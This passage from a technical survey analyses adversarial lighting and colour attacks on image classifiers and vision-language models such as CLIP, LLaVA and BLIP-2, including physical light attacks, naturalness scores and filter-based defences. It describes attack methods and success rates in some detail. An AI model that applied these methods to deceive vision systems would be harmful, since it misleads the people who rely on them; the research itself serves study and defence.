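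Because ALA's curves have negative slopes, they also lack the exact immunity to median filtering that never-falling curves have, so the filter may alter part of the change in textured areas.

Huang and colleagues start the search from a random curve, not the straight diagonal that leaves the picture unchanged. They draw the slope parameter for each of the 64 pieces at random between −0.2 and 0.8, so on average 13 pieces slope downwards. The parameters average 0.3, so after the division by their sum, the curve's actual slopes run from about −0.7 to 2.7. This start typically moves a tone in the middle of the range by about 6 percent of the range before the classifier has any influence. Where the curve is steepest, it makes the photograph's faint grain almost three times as strong, so ALA's change is not entirely smooth.

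Huang and colleagues added the random start because the term against flat pieces had made the distribution of lightness more ordinary, which lowered the success rate. Starting from a random curve gives the image an unusual distribution that most viewers would still accept. They also run the search for all 100 steps, even if it fools the classifier sooner, and keep the latest image that fools it. If the search stopped at the first success, it would often end within a few steps, before the naturalness term had much effect. Photographs that the classifier already got wrong would also stay unaltered, even though other classifiers might get them right.

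Both choices mainly improved transfer between models. Without them, 19 percent of images made against ResNet-50 fooled VGG-19. The random start raised this to 39 percent, and also running the search to the end raised it to 44 percent. Much of the transfer seems to come from starting with a fairly large change, as with Natural Color Fool's random draws.

### Success and transfer

Huang and colleagues tested ALA on 3,000 ImageNet photographs, three from each class. The table gives success rates in percent for images made against ResNet-50. EdgeFool, an earlier attack that changes lightness, trains a small network for each image to exaggerate the image's fine detail so that the classifier mislabels it.

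| Attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | MobileNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 92.9 | 6.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.0 | 10.1 | 9.7 | 10.2 |
| ColorFool | 90.6 | 19.4 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| EdgeFool | 99.3 | 23.7 | 34.1 | 32.6 |
| ACE | 96.8 | 41.0 | 61.7 | 58.0 |
| ALA | 97.5 | 28.6 | 44.1 | 43.4 |

ALA did about equally well when it attacked the other three networks directly, succeeding 96.2 to 99.1 percent of the time. On 1,095 photographs from Places-365, a collection labelled by type of scene, it fooled three networks 96.4 to 99.0 percent of the time. An attacker who has a network's gradients can therefore usually fool it by changing lightness with one curve.

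ALA transferred far better than the two noise attacks, but a stronger noise attack might have transferred better than these did. Projected gradient descent was limited to changes of 2/255 here, a quarter of the common 8/255, and Carlini and Wagner's attack is designed to find the smallest change that works. On Places-365, Carlini–Wagner images made against ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-161 39.8 percent of the time, close to ALA's 43.0 percent.

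ACE transferred better than ALA in every combination of networks. It bends three colour curves instead of one lightness curve, and its images were further from the originals on an automatic similarity score. ACE's transfer rates here are also much higher than the 12 to 16 percent its inventors reported for three modern networks with images made against Inception v3, so results from separate papers are not interchangeable, even for the same attack.

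### Vignetting and exposure

Lenses tend to darken the corners of a photograph, an effect called vignetting. Tian, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AVA*, made an attack of it by multiplying each pixel by a factor

$$V=\frac{1}{\big(1+(R/f)^2\big)^2}\,\big(1-\alpha R\big)\,\tau$$

Here $R$ is the pixel's distance from the centre, $f$ is the focal length, $\alpha$ controls additional darkening towards the edges, and $\tau$ depends on the camera's tilt. When $R$ is half of $f$, the first term is $1/1.25^2$, or 0.64. If $\alpha R$ is 0.1 and the camera is level, the pixel keeps $0.64\times0.9$, or 58 percent, of its value.

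An attack that adjusted just the focal length, $\alpha$ and two tilt angles fooled four networks on only 9 to 21 percent of a set of ImageNet-style photographs. Tian and colleagues then let the middle term vary from pixel to pixel. A penalty kept the term close to the physical formula near the centre of the picture, but did not apply outside a closed curve, whose shape the attack could also change. The success rate rose to between 97 and 99 percent.

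Most of this gain came from no longer requiring the darkening to be smooth, as it is in real vignetting. When every pixel near the edge has its own multiplier, the darkened border can contain a fine pattern, which a denoiser might weaken like any other. The evidence that vignetting itself misleads classifiers comes from the four-number attack, which succeeds much less often.

The two groups also disagree about whether vignetting looks natural. Tian and colleagues point out that it occurs in almost all optical systems and that people accept it in photographs. Huang and colleagues reply that it lowers image quality and is uncommon enough in images to look suspicious.

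Jadena, an attack that Ruijun Gao and colleagues published in 2022, combines exposure changes with noise. It was originally designed to hide an object from software that looks for whatever a group of photographs has in common. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as adjusting the exposure of each part of the picture and an added noise pattern at the same time. Slowly varying exposure should largely survive a denoiser's smoothing, but the noise pattern, which the attack optimises to work with the exposure, may not.

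### Relighting a face

A lightness curve takes no account of where the light comes from. In *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) changed the direction and strength of the light on a face instead. They treat the photograph $I$ as reflectance $R$ multiplied by shading:

$$I=R\odot f(N,L)$$

The normals $N$ record which way each point of the face is turned. The lighting $L$ consists of nine numbers, called spherical harmonics coefficients, that describe how much light arrives from each broad direction. If the lighting changes to $\hat L$, the new photograph is

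$$\hat I=\frac{f(N,\hat L)}{f(N,L)}\odot I$$

The reflectance cancels out, so the attack doesn't need to estimate it. If the shading on the left cheek falls from 0.8 to 0.4, every pixel value there halves, so skin at 180 becomes 90 and a dark mole at 60 becomes 30. If the shading on the right cheek rises from 0.4 to 0.8 at the same time, skin at 90 becomes 180. A lightness curve could not darken one cheek and lighten the other in this way, because it gives equally light pixels the same new value on both sides of the face.

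A face-recognition system turns each photograph into a list of numbers and compares two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues searched for lighting that minimised the similarity between the original and relit faces. They took ten gradient steps and limited how far each of the nine numbers describing the lighting could change. In their illustration, the similarity fell from 0.81 to 0.41. They also trained a network to predict harmful lighting in one step, for attackers who need a faster method.

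To reproduce the lighting on real people, they photographed a volunteer, calculated harmful lighting for the photograph, and had a robotic arm move a small lamp. The arm adjusted the lamp after each new camera frame until the lighting matched the calculated lighting. The method is precise, but it requires special equipment and a person who stays still. Huang and colleagues criticise the attack for considering only a point light. This criticism applies more to the physical version, which uses a single lamp, than to the digital one, whose nine numbers can represent light from several directions.

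### Relighting attacks on vision-language models

Since 2025, researchers have used light attacks against models that take both images and text. One of these, CLIP, measures how well a picture matches a written label, so it can classify an image by choosing the best match from a list of labels. Others, such as LLaVA and BLIP-2, write captions and answer questions about a picture.

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *When Lighting Deceives*, describe the light in a scene with three lamps. Each has a position $(x_i,y_i)$, an intensity $I_i$ and a radius $r_i$, and the light at a point $z$ is

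$$F(z)=\sum_{i=1}^{3} I_i\exp\left(-\frac{\|z-(x_i,y_i)\|^2}{2r_i^2}\right)$$

The attack arranges lamps whose brightness falls to 61 percent of its peak one radius away and 14 percent two radii away. It gives this light pattern to IC-Light, a diffusion model trained to relight photographs, which redraws the picture under the new light. The attack needs no gradients. It tries 20 lighting arrangements per round for up to 200 rounds, concentrating each new round on settings similar to those that worked best. Penalties keep the lamps apart and the picture similar to the original.

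*Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a coloured triangle of light. Nine numbers define the triangle: two for its position, one for its size, three for its colour and three for its corners. The triangle is half transparent and covers at most about 5 percent of a square image. A genetic algorithm keeps the best triangles out of 50, mixes their settings, makes random changes, and repeats this up to 200 times.

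Both groups used the same 300 photographs and 80 possible labels. The table gives the accuracy of four versions of CLIP in percent.

| Model | Original | Random relighting | Optimised relighting | Optimised triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 71 | 46 | 29 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 81 | 64 | 23 |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 93 | 84 | 36 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 67 | 51 | 11 |

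Random relighting alone causes about half of OpenCLIP's loss of accuracy and more than half of OpenAI CLIP's, so a large part of the loss does not depend on the search.

The light itself may not cause the errors, because IC-Light redraws the whole picture and may alter details as well as lighting. Yang and colleagues report that its two standard modes change the content of pictures, especially in the background. GPT-4o also rated the relit images as less natural, scoring the originals at 3.65 on a four-point scale, the randomly relit ones at 2.2 to 2.6 and the optimised ones at 2.1 to 2.2. A test that redrew each photograph under its original light would help to separate the effect of lighting from that of other changes.

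The triangle was much more effective, but it hardly changes the lighting in the way ALA does. It adds a coloured shape with sharp edges at a carefully chosen place, where it may hide part of an object or look like a different object. One model described a tyre under such a triangle as a pink umbrella.

Images made against CLIP also misled models that write answers. LLaVA-1.5 answered 68 percent of questions about the original photographs correctly, 59 percent after random relighting, 48 percent after optimised relighting and 24 percent with the triangle. One version of BLIP-2 scored 63, 48, 38 and 6 percent under the same conditions. Some of this transfer is unsurprising because LLaVA-1.5 uses the OpenAI CLIP image encoder that the images were designed to fool.

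Zhao, Hu and colleagues also reproduced their triangles with a torch, a coloured plastic sheet and a paper cutout. They filmed objects for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod and counted the video frames that each model got wrong. The digital triangles had been most effective against OpenAI CLIP, but it was among the models more resistant to the physical ones. A high digital success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how well a light attack works in a room.

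Yang and colleagues tested ALA on vision-language models, alongside several other attacks and their own, LightD. LightD prompts GPT-4o to choose two colours of light and a lighting direction that will obscure details in the photograph. It uses these choices to make a colour-gradient picture, which guides IC-Light. It then uses the target model's gradients to adjust first the colours and then the colour-gradient picture. The table gives two models' percentage accuracy on questions about 1,000 photographs.

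| Attack | BLIP | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5 | 56.8 |
| ALA | 79.8 | 51.1 |
| Jadena | 75.2 | 48.5 |
| ColorFool | 68.8 | 44.0 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 61.2 | 42.9 |
| EdgeFool | 58.5 | 51.1 |
| LightD | 58.3 | 40.3 |

ALA fooled ImageNet classifiers almost every time, but it lowered the accuracy of these models by only six or seven points. The much simpler hue and saturation shift lowered it by two to four times as much. Yang and colleagues had to give the older attacks a new objective because these models produce sentences instead of class scores, and ALA might do better with an objective designed for it.

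Most of LightD's strength comes from adjusting individual pixels of the gradient picture. Yang and colleagues measured BLIP-2's captions with CIDEr, which scores agreement with captions written by people. The score was 1.33 on the original photographs. It fell to 1.14 when the attack adjusted only the colours of the light, to 0.87 when it adjusted only the pixels of the gradient picture, and to 0.81 when it adjusted both. Choosing the first colours at random instead of asking GPT-4o made almost no difference. As with vignetting, the attack was much weaker when it could vary only a few properties of the light.

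The vision-language models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures do not show how current systems respond. The attacks have since spread beyond single images. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (2025) targets agents that follow written directions through a building, either by finding one disruptive setting for the indoor lights or by switching them on and off at chosen moments. The attacker controls only the lights, so real lighting can produce every change the agent's camera records.

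## Keeping the altered image natural

An attacker who does not limit the size of the change needs another way to keep the image plausible. ColorFool restricts the colours of a few kinds of region, and Natural Color Fool borrows colours from real scenes. ALA, ReColorAdv and ACE restrict the curve or colour map itself, using no information about what the picture shows. They do this with either a hard limit or a penalty added to the loss. Unlike a hard limit, a penalty can be outweighed if the change makes the classifier more likely to err.

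### ALA's range limit

ALA applies its curve $F$ only between the darkest and lightest values that the photograph already contains. A pixel of lightness $L$ gets the new value

$$L'=L_{\min}+(L_{\max}-L_{\min})\;F\!\left(\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}\right)$$

Huang and colleagues give two reasons for this limit. Values near the ends of the scale look under- or overexposed, and the range of lightness in a photograph is characteristic of its scene. If the lightness in a photograph of a foggy harbour runs from 40 to 80, a rising curve keeps it between 40 and 80, so the attack cannot turn the fog black.

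But the limit depends on the image's two most extreme pixels. A photo of a sunlit street with a black shadow under a car and a white glint on its windscreen already covers nearly the whole scale, so the limit rules out almost nothing.

Negative slopes also allow the curve to leave the photograph's lightness range and come back. Suppose a curve has four pieces with slopes (1.5, 1.5, −0.5, −0.5), which sum to 2. It reaches 0.75 after the first piece and 1.5 after the second, then falls to 1.25 and finally 1. In a photograph whose lightness runs from 25 to 75, this curve sends a middle tone of 50 to 100, which is pure white. The algorithm in the first version of the paper has no step that clips such values to the photograph's range. The excess is usually small at the random start. For example, a first piece with slope −0.2 takes the darkest tones about 1 percent of the range below the minimum.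 But nothing in the formula prevents the search from increasing the excess.

### ALA's penalty on flat pieces

Where a curve is flat, it gives different tones the same lightness. One flat piece out of 64 merges tones that were at most 1.6 units apart, which few people would notice. If ten neighbouring pieces are flat, everything between about 80 and 96 can become a single tone, and the clouds in a bright sky turn into a blank patch. Huang and colleagues saw patches like this in their early results and traced them to slopes close to zero. In the first version of the paper, they therefore add this term to the margin loss, with a weight of 0.3:

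$$\mathcal L_R=-\frac1T\sum_{j=1}^{T}|\theta_j|$$

Because the search lowers the total loss, the minus sign causes the search to make every slope steeper, whether positive or negative. The term therefore still allows negative slopes, which reverse light and dark.

Equation 5 in the final version of the paper appears to have the opposite sign, a plus instead of a minus. If the search still minimises the sum, a plus sign would pull the slopes towards zero and create the flat patches that the term is meant to prevent. It would also make the curve unstable, because the curve's formula would end up dividing by a sum close to zero. No slope starts above 0.8, and a step that follows the penalty alone moves each one by about 0.06, so all of them would be close to zero after about 13 such steps. The minus sign fits the stated aim, so the plus sign is probably a misprint, unless the attack subtracts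 the term from the loss.

Even with the right sign, the term does not measure how flat the curve is. The curve's formula divides by the sum of the slopes, so multiplying all of them by a positive number $c$ gives

$$F_{c\theta}=F_\theta,\qquad \mathcal L_R(c\theta)=c\,\mathcal L_R(\theta)$$

Doubling every slope doubles the reward without changing the resulting picture. The slopes (1, 1, 1, 1) leave a photograph unchanged and give a value of −1. The slopes (0, 0, 2, 2) give the same value, although they merge the darker half of the photograph's tonal range into one tone. Doubling these to (0, 0, 4, 4) produces the same damaged picture but gives −2, a better value than the unchanged photograph gets.

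Dividing the slopes by their average first would remove the effect of scale but would not fix the penalty. The term would equal −1 for any curve that never falls, whatever its shape, and for a curve with reversals it would improve as the curve went up and down more.

The penalty can still work in practice because its gradient has the same size for every slope, so a step of gradient descent adds as much to a slope of 0.05 as to one of 0.75. Adding 0.5 to both gives 0.55 and 1.25, which reduces the ratio between them from 15 to about 2.3. Small slopes gain the most in relative terms, so flat pieces tend to disappear.

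The same mechanism can also strengthen the photograph's faint grain. Once the wrong class leads by 0.2, the margin loss stops changing and only the penalty has a gradient. The attack rescales every gradient to the same length, so it keeps taking full steps. Each step moves every slope about 0.06 further from zero, including the negative ones, which are about 13 of the 64 at a typical random start. If the penalty acted alone for long enough, all the slopes would become about equally steep. The curve would then rise in 51 pieces and fall in 13, with a true slope of about 1.7 in either direction, and the grain would be about 1.7 times as strong. A real search may not get that far, because the margin loss acts again whenever the classifier's answer changes back.

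### What the constraints cost

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on ResNet-50. The basic curve fooled the model on 84.33 percent of images, and adding the naturalness constraints lowered the rate to about 74 percent. When the search allowed negative slopes and started from a random curve, the rate was 99.04 percent without the constraints, and adding them lowered it only to 97.53 percent.

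Adding the constraints to the freer attack also improved its NIQE, an automatic quality score where lower is better, from 38.3 to 28.6. This is the main evidence that the constraints make the images more natural, and its strength depends on what NIQE measures.

### Limits in ReColorAdv and ACE

ReColorAdv limits how far each colour may move from its original, while ALA limits only the range of lightness in the result. In a photograph that covers the whole lightness scale, ALA can therefore move a middle tone by 50 units, while ReColorAdv in LUV can move it by 6.

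A limit on each colour is not enough to keep a colour map smooth. In ReColorAdv's LUV grid, neighbouring points in a colour channel are about 0.032 apart, and each may move by 0.06. Two neighbours could move 0.12 in relation to each other, nearly four times the distance between them, so two almost identical blues could end up clearly different. Laidlaw and Feizi first stated a hard limit on such differences, but it was difficult to enforce during the search. They replaced it with a penalty, to which they gave a weight of 0.05:

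$$\mathcal L_{\text{smooth}}=\sum_j\sum_{k\in N(j)}\big\|(\theta_j-g_j)-(\theta_k-g_k)\big\|_2$$

Here $g_j$ is a grid colour, $\theta_j$ is its new colour, and $N(j)$ is the set of its neighbours in the grid. The penalty is zero when every colour shifts by the same amount, so it limits how unevenly the colours change, while the colour limit controls the size of the change.

Because the differences are not squared, the penalty is no lower for gradual changes than for abrupt ones. Along a row of grid points, one jump of 0.12 adds as much to the penalty as four jumps of 0.03. If the differences were squared, the single jump would add four times as much as the four smaller jumps combined. This may be one reason Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw patches of odd colour in ReColorAdv's images.

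In ACE, the limits on each curve's rises prevent reversals and keep every value on the scale, but they allow flat pieces. Only the penalty for moving away from a straight line discourages flat pieces. Because the rises must add up to 1, the search cannot reduce this penalty by rescaling the curve, whereas in ALA it can.

None of these rules depends on which object the colour belongs to. A slight green tint may look ordinary on a wall and make a face look ill, but the penalty is the same for both.

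### Scores that compare an image with its original

LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, measures how different two images look to a trained neural network. The network processes both images, and the score adds up the differences between its internal activations. Xiang, Liu and Zheng (2021), in *Improving Visual Quality of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Wavelet-VAE*, write the sum as

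$$\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}d\big(f^{\,l}_{hw},\,f^{\,l}_{0,hw}\big)$$

Here $f^{\,l}_{hw}$ and $f^{\,l}_{0,hw}$ are the activations of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$ for the two images, $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, and $d$ is a distance, which is 0 for identical images.

LPIPS figures from different papers are not always comparable. Laidlaw and Feizi computed LPIPS with AlexNet, while Xiang and colleagues used VGG. Xiang and colleagues also report scores on a scale where the best images are close to 100, although their printed formula gives an unchanged image a score of 0.

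Laidlaw and Feizi found that adding ReColorAdv to bounded noise made the attack much stronger with little increase, and sometimes a decrease, in LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. This supports their claim that the combined change is hard to see. But LPIPS compares an image with one particular original, so it doesn't measure whether the image looks natural. A convincing photograph of a street at dusk would be far from a daytime photograph of the same street.

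### Scores that need no original

The natural image quality evaluator, or NIQE, compares a picture with photographs in general. It collects statistics of local contrast from many patches, summarises them by a mean $\nu_1$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_1$, and measures how far these are from the values $\nu_2$ and $\Sigma_2$ for a set of undistorted photographs:

$$\mathrm{NIQE}=\sqrt{(\nu_1-\nu_2)^\top\left(\frac{\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2}{2}\right)^{-1}(\nu_1-\nu_2)}$$

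The perception-based image quality evaluator (PIQE) divides the picture into blocks, selects those with noticeable detail, and estimates noise and other distortion from the variation inside each one. Lower is better for both scores, and the usual implementations of both convert the picture to greyscale first.

Neural image assessment (NIMA) is a network trained to predict how people would rate a photograph on a scale from 1 (worst) to 10 (best). Shamsabadi et al. and Yuan et al. both chose it because earlier work found that its scores agree well with human preferences.

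Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which Huang and colleagues also use, compares two collections of images. It needs a function $k$ that is large when two images, or two lists of features computed from them, are similar:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb E[k(x,x')]+\mathbb E[k(y,y')]-2\,\mathbb E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are drawn from the original photographs, and $y$ and $y'$ from the altered ones. If the two collections have the same distribution, the MMD is zero. An attack that replaced each photograph with another from the same collection would also give zero, so a low MMD does not mean that any given image has kept its content or looks right.

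### Do the scores measure naturalness?

The scores below, from Huang and colleagues, are for images made against ResNet-50. FilterFool, one of the attacks in the comparison, trains a network to imitate ordinary photo filters.

| Attack | LPIPS | PIQE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 0.005 | 8.1 | 47.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.005 | 10.4 | 47.8 |
| ColorFool | 0.208 | 13.4 | 44.6 |
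| ACE | 0.297 | 12.8 | 41.6 |
| EdgeFool | 0.127 | 12.2 | 38.7 |
| FilterFool | 0.111 | 16.4 | 39.7 |
| ALA | 0.124 | 10.4 | 28.6 |

Among the attacks that change colour, lightness or detail, ALA has the best PIQE and by far the best NIQE. Its LPIPS is close to EdgeFool's and slightly worse than FilterFool's.

The NIQE result is weak evidence of naturalness, because the two noise attacks have the worst NIQE in the table even though their LPIPS of 0.005 means that their images are almost identical to the originals. If NIQE measured naturalness here, all five of the other attacks would have made ordinary photographs look more natural. The final version of the paper adds a momentum attack, a noise attack that carries part of each step's direction over to the next. Its images are noisier than those from the first two noise attacks but score better on both NIQE and PIQE.

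NIQE may be responding to stronger fine contrast. EdgeFool, which exaggerates fine detail, has the second-best score, and ALA's random start makes the grain stronger in parts of the picture. Huang and colleagues' tests of ALA's components on ResNet-50 fit this explanation:

| Version of ALA | LPIPS | PIQE | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No random start, stopping at the first success | 0.052 | 12.9 | 40.1 |
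| Random start, stopping at the first success | 0.102 | 11.9 | 32.5 |
| Random start, running all 100 steps | 0.124 | 10.4 | 28.6 |

As the images moved further from the originals, both quality scores improved. Huang and colleagues also compared attacks with and without the slope penalty when there was no random start. The penalty kept images closer to the originals, lowering LPIPS from 0.060 to 0.049, but NIQE was almost unchanged, at 40.0 with the penalty and 39.9 without it. NIQE improved greatly only when the penalty was combined with a random start, which is also when the penalty can enlarge negative slopes.

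Another weakness of NIQE and PIQE for judging colour attacks is that they use only a greyscale copy of the image. ColorFool and cAdv preserve lightness, so this copy changes little, and an image with a purple river can score almost as well as one with a blue river.

NIMA does use colour, but it doesn't reliably penalise odd colours either. Yuan and colleagues report these averages, from one version of NIMA for technical quality and another for aesthetic quality:

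| Images | Technical | Aesthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 5.03 | 4.46 |
| ACE | 5.01 | 4.33 |
| Natural Color Fool | 4.94 | 4.36 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 4.92 | 4.33 |
| ColorFool | 4.92 | 4.44 |
| ReColorAdv | 4.89 | 4.12 |
| cAdv | 4.72 | 4.22 |

They conclude from the small drop for Natural Color Fool that it does not harm perceived quality. But the hue and saturation shift, which other researchers criticise for its green skies and purple fields, has almost the same technical score. (Yuan and colleagues name a collection of aesthetic ratings as the training data for the technical version and a collection of distorted images for the aesthetic one, so the two labels may be the wrong way round.)

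Shamsabadi and colleagues' results show more clearly that this measure cannot establish that an attack looks natural. They removed ColorFool's colour rules and described the resulting colours as unrealistic, yet these images scored at least as high as unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, they scored 5.23 to 5.25, and the unaltered photographs scored 5.23. On photographs of places, they scored 5.20 to 5.24, and the unaltered photographs scored 5.02.

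NIMA's ranking also differs from viewers' preferences in at least one comparison. ACE scores higher than ReColorAdv on both versions of NIMA, but the viewers in Zhao and colleagues' study preferred ReColorAdv to a revised version of ACE's filter.

### What people notice

Human studies avoid these problems, but their results depend on whether participants can see the original. Participants would immediately notice that a red car had been changed to blue if they saw both images side by side, but the blue car looks normal on its own. Huang and colleagues' argument for ALA applies to viewers who see only the altered photograph.

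When Sen and colleagues asked participants to compare altered photographs with the originals, the participants noticed shifts across the whole photograph that were far smaller than the largest changes most colour attacks make. People would probably notice most of these attacks if they could see the original too.

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad and colleagues ran a three-second test in which people picked the real photograph from each pair. The researchers selected 200 altered images per attack. At least ten people judged each pair, and 598 people took part. The researchers also made two deliberately strong versions of a noise attack to test whether people would accept any large change. The middle column gives the average size of the largest change in an image, on a scale from 0 to 1.

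| Images | Largest change | Altered image chosen as real (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.054 | 50.6 |
| Iterative noise | 0.051 | 49.7 |
| Strong noise | 0.210 | 35.5 |
| Stronger noise | 0.347 | 33.2 |
| cAdv, hints in 2 clusters | 0.489 | 43.7 |
| cAdv, hints in 4 clusters | 0.448 | 47.3 |
| cAdv, hints in 8 clusters | 0.425 | 47.6 |

If people either recognise the altered image or guess, a rate of 47.3 percent means that they recognised it about 5 percent of the time. By the same estimate, they recognised images with the strongest noise 34 percent of the time, although the noise's largest change was smaller than cAdv's. This is good evidence that people accept a smooth colour change more readily than noise, but the comparison is not exact because the strong noise had a larger L2 norm than the colour changes.

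cAdv was also more convincing when its hints covered more of the picture, the same change that tended to reduce its transfer between classifiers.

The study probably tested, at least in part, whether a recoloured image passes as real beside an unrelated photograph, although its description suggests that participants saw each altered image next to its own original. People chose the ordinary noise images as real 75 percent of the time when the images showed a merganser, a kind of duck, but only 27 percent when they showed a photocopier. If both images in a pair had shown the same photograph, the rate should have been about 50 percent for every class, because the noise is almost invisible. Bhattad and colleagues explain that users favoured some classes over others, which makes sense only if a pair could show two different subjects. They also report 600 unique pairs per attack, more than 200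 images could form if each were paired only with its own original. Comparison with an unrelated photograph is an easier test for the attacker than comparison with the original, and three seconds gave participants little time to look for mistakes.

Fazlija and colleagues' *SCOOTER* study used ratings of how modified each image looked, which comes closer to judging an image without its original. cAdv, which had done well in its inventors' study, was one of the three colour attacks that failed in this later, independent one. Differences between the tests could explain this. A forced choice after three seconds can miss slight oddities that a rating picks up, and a minority of obviously strange images can lower an average rating.

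Huang and colleagues report no human study of ALA, and it is not among the three colour attacks in *SCOOTER*. They judge its naturalness from the automatic scores and their own inspection of examples. They say ALA's images look like the same scene in different light, while those from ACE and FilterFool look obviously processed. A direct test would mix ALA's images with real photographs and ask people to rate each one without seeing its original. It should include smoothly shaded objects, such as faces and balls, because a reversal of light and dark would be easiest to see on them.

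## Measured success against denoising defences

In three experiments, colour attacks kept most of their success after image cleaning. Shamsabadi and colleagues tested ColorFool against simple filters, Yuan and colleagues tested Natural Color Fool (NCF) against five defences, and *NatADiff* includes a test of a diffusion purifier. It is harder to tell how much of this success comes from the smoothness of the colour changes, because cleaning an image causes errors of its own and the noise attacks used for comparison were often weak or missing.

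### Simple filters

Shamsabadi and colleagues filtered adversarial images with 14 settings of rounding, median filtering and JPEG compression. They compared three colour attacks with four attacks that keep the norm of the pixel changes small. Of these four, the basic iterative method (BIM) is close to projected gradient descent, and its translation-invariant version (TI-BIM) smooths the gradient at every step. DeepFool searches for the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier. SparseFool changes only a few pixels, but by large amounts.

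The result reported for each attack is from the filter that lowered its success rate most. This favours the defender, who would normally have to choose a filter without knowing which attack to expect.

ColorFool, a version of it without colour rules, and Hosseini and Poovendran's hue and saturation shift all kept success rates above 60 percent after denoising, on every dataset and against all three networks. The filters restored the original class for around 70 percent of DeepFool and SparseFool images. On ImageNet and on photographs of places, BIM and TI-BIM had higher success rates than DeepFool and SparseFool, but lower rates than the colour attacks.

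Without a filter, ColorFool fooled the same networks on 92 to 100 percent of images. If its rate against the best filter was just above 60 percent, that filter undid up to two fifths of the attack's successes and left most of them intact.

The attacks' stopping rules probably affected these results. DeepFool moves an image only slightly past the boundary between two classes, so almost any disturbance can push it back. BIM, as Shamsabadi and colleagues describe it, also stops as soon as the classifier's answer changes. ColorFool stops at its first success too, but its random colour change may put the image well inside the wrong class. A noise attack that continued after its first success would have been a harder test for the filters.

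The measure of success also includes some of the filters' own mistakes, because an attack counts as successful whenever the network's answer differs from the one it gave for the clean, unfiltered photograph. If JPEG compression alone makes a network mistake a wolf for a husky, that error counts as a success for the attack.

### Filters as detectors

A defender can also use a filter to detect an attack. The classifier labels the image before and after filtering, and a large disagreement between the two answers suggests that the image depended on something the filter removed. With $p(x)$ for the classifier's list of class probabilities and $D$ for the filter, the disagreement is

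$$d(x)=\|p(x)-p(D(x))\|_1=\sum_i|p_i(x)-p_i(D(x))|$$

The disagreement runs from 0, when the two answers are identical, to 2, when they give all the probability to different classes. If the probabilities for three classes change from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the disagreement is 0.6 + 0.6 + 0 = 1.2.

Clean photographs also give some disagreement, so the defender needs a threshold. Shamsabadi and colleagues set it so that 5 percent of clean training photographs exceeded it. At that rate, a site that received a million ordinary photographs would flag about 50,000 of them. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

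The table gives the share of adversarial images that went undetected when the researchers used all the filters. They made the images to fool ResNet-50, using photographs of 60 types of private scene.

| Attack | Undetected (%) |
|---|---|
| DeepFool | 1 |
| BIM | 5 |
| SparseFool | 11 |
| TI-BIM | 19 |
| ColorFool without colour rules | 72 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 73 |
| ColorFool | 75 |

A detector of this kind misses an attack that survives the filter, because the classifier gives the same wrong answer before and after filtering. The three colour attacks are detected at almost the same rate, so ColorFool's rules about sky, water and plants have very little effect on it. JPEG was generally the most effective filter for detection.

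Shamsabadi and colleagues suggest spatial frequency as one reason for the gap. The TI-BIM results give this some support. TI-BIM smooths the gradient, which makes the pattern coarser, and nearly four times as many of its images escaped detection as BIM's. But the researchers also noticed that images made against more accurate networks resisted filters better, and attributed this to the larger changes such networks require. The size of a change therefore matters as well, and the colour changes were by far the largest.

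The 5 percent false-alarm rate applies to each filter setting separately, and Shamsabadi and colleagues do not give a combined rate. If an alarm from any one of the 14 settings were enough to flag an image, and the alarms were independent, the detector would flag 51 percent of clean photographs. Real alarms overlap a good deal, so the true figure would be lower, but it could still be well above 5 percent. The detector caught 25 percent of ColorFool images, which might not be far above its rate for clean photographs. This uncertainty does not affect the gap between the two kinds of attack, because the same thresholds applied to every attack.

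### Five defences against six colour attacks

Yuan and colleagues made adversarial images to fool Inception v3, then tested them against five defences on other networks. Three of the defences protected VGG-19: JPEG compression; ComDefend, which compresses and rebuilds an image with neural networks; and NRP, a network trained to remove adversarial perturbations. The other two, R&P and HGD, came with their inventors' own classifiers. R&P resizes the image and pads its edges at random. HGD is the learned denoiser that had no effect on Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency perturbations.

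The table gives error rates in percent. The VGG-19 column shows results without a defence, as a baseline for the next three columns.

| Images | VGG-19 | JPEG | ComDefend | NRP | R&P | HGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 11.4 | 17.4 | 28.2 | 16.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Hue and saturation shift | 45.8 | 52.7 | 62.2 | 53.7 | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| ReColorAdv | 19.9 | 26.9 | 38.0 | 27.6 | 7.8 | 5.6 |
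| cAdv | 23.4 | 30.6 | 40.9 | 36.2 | 12.4 | 10.5 |
| ColorFool | 31.8 | 42.1 | 65.8 | 43.6 | 8.9 | 7.5 |
| ACE | 24.1 | 31.2 | 47.4 | 32.6 | 6.1 | 3.8 |
| NCF | 57.7 | 62.6 | 73.5 | 66.2 | 26.0 | 23.5 |

JPEG, ComDefend and NRP each raised VGG-19's error rate for all six attacks. Yuan and colleagues conclude that such defences can strengthen NCF.

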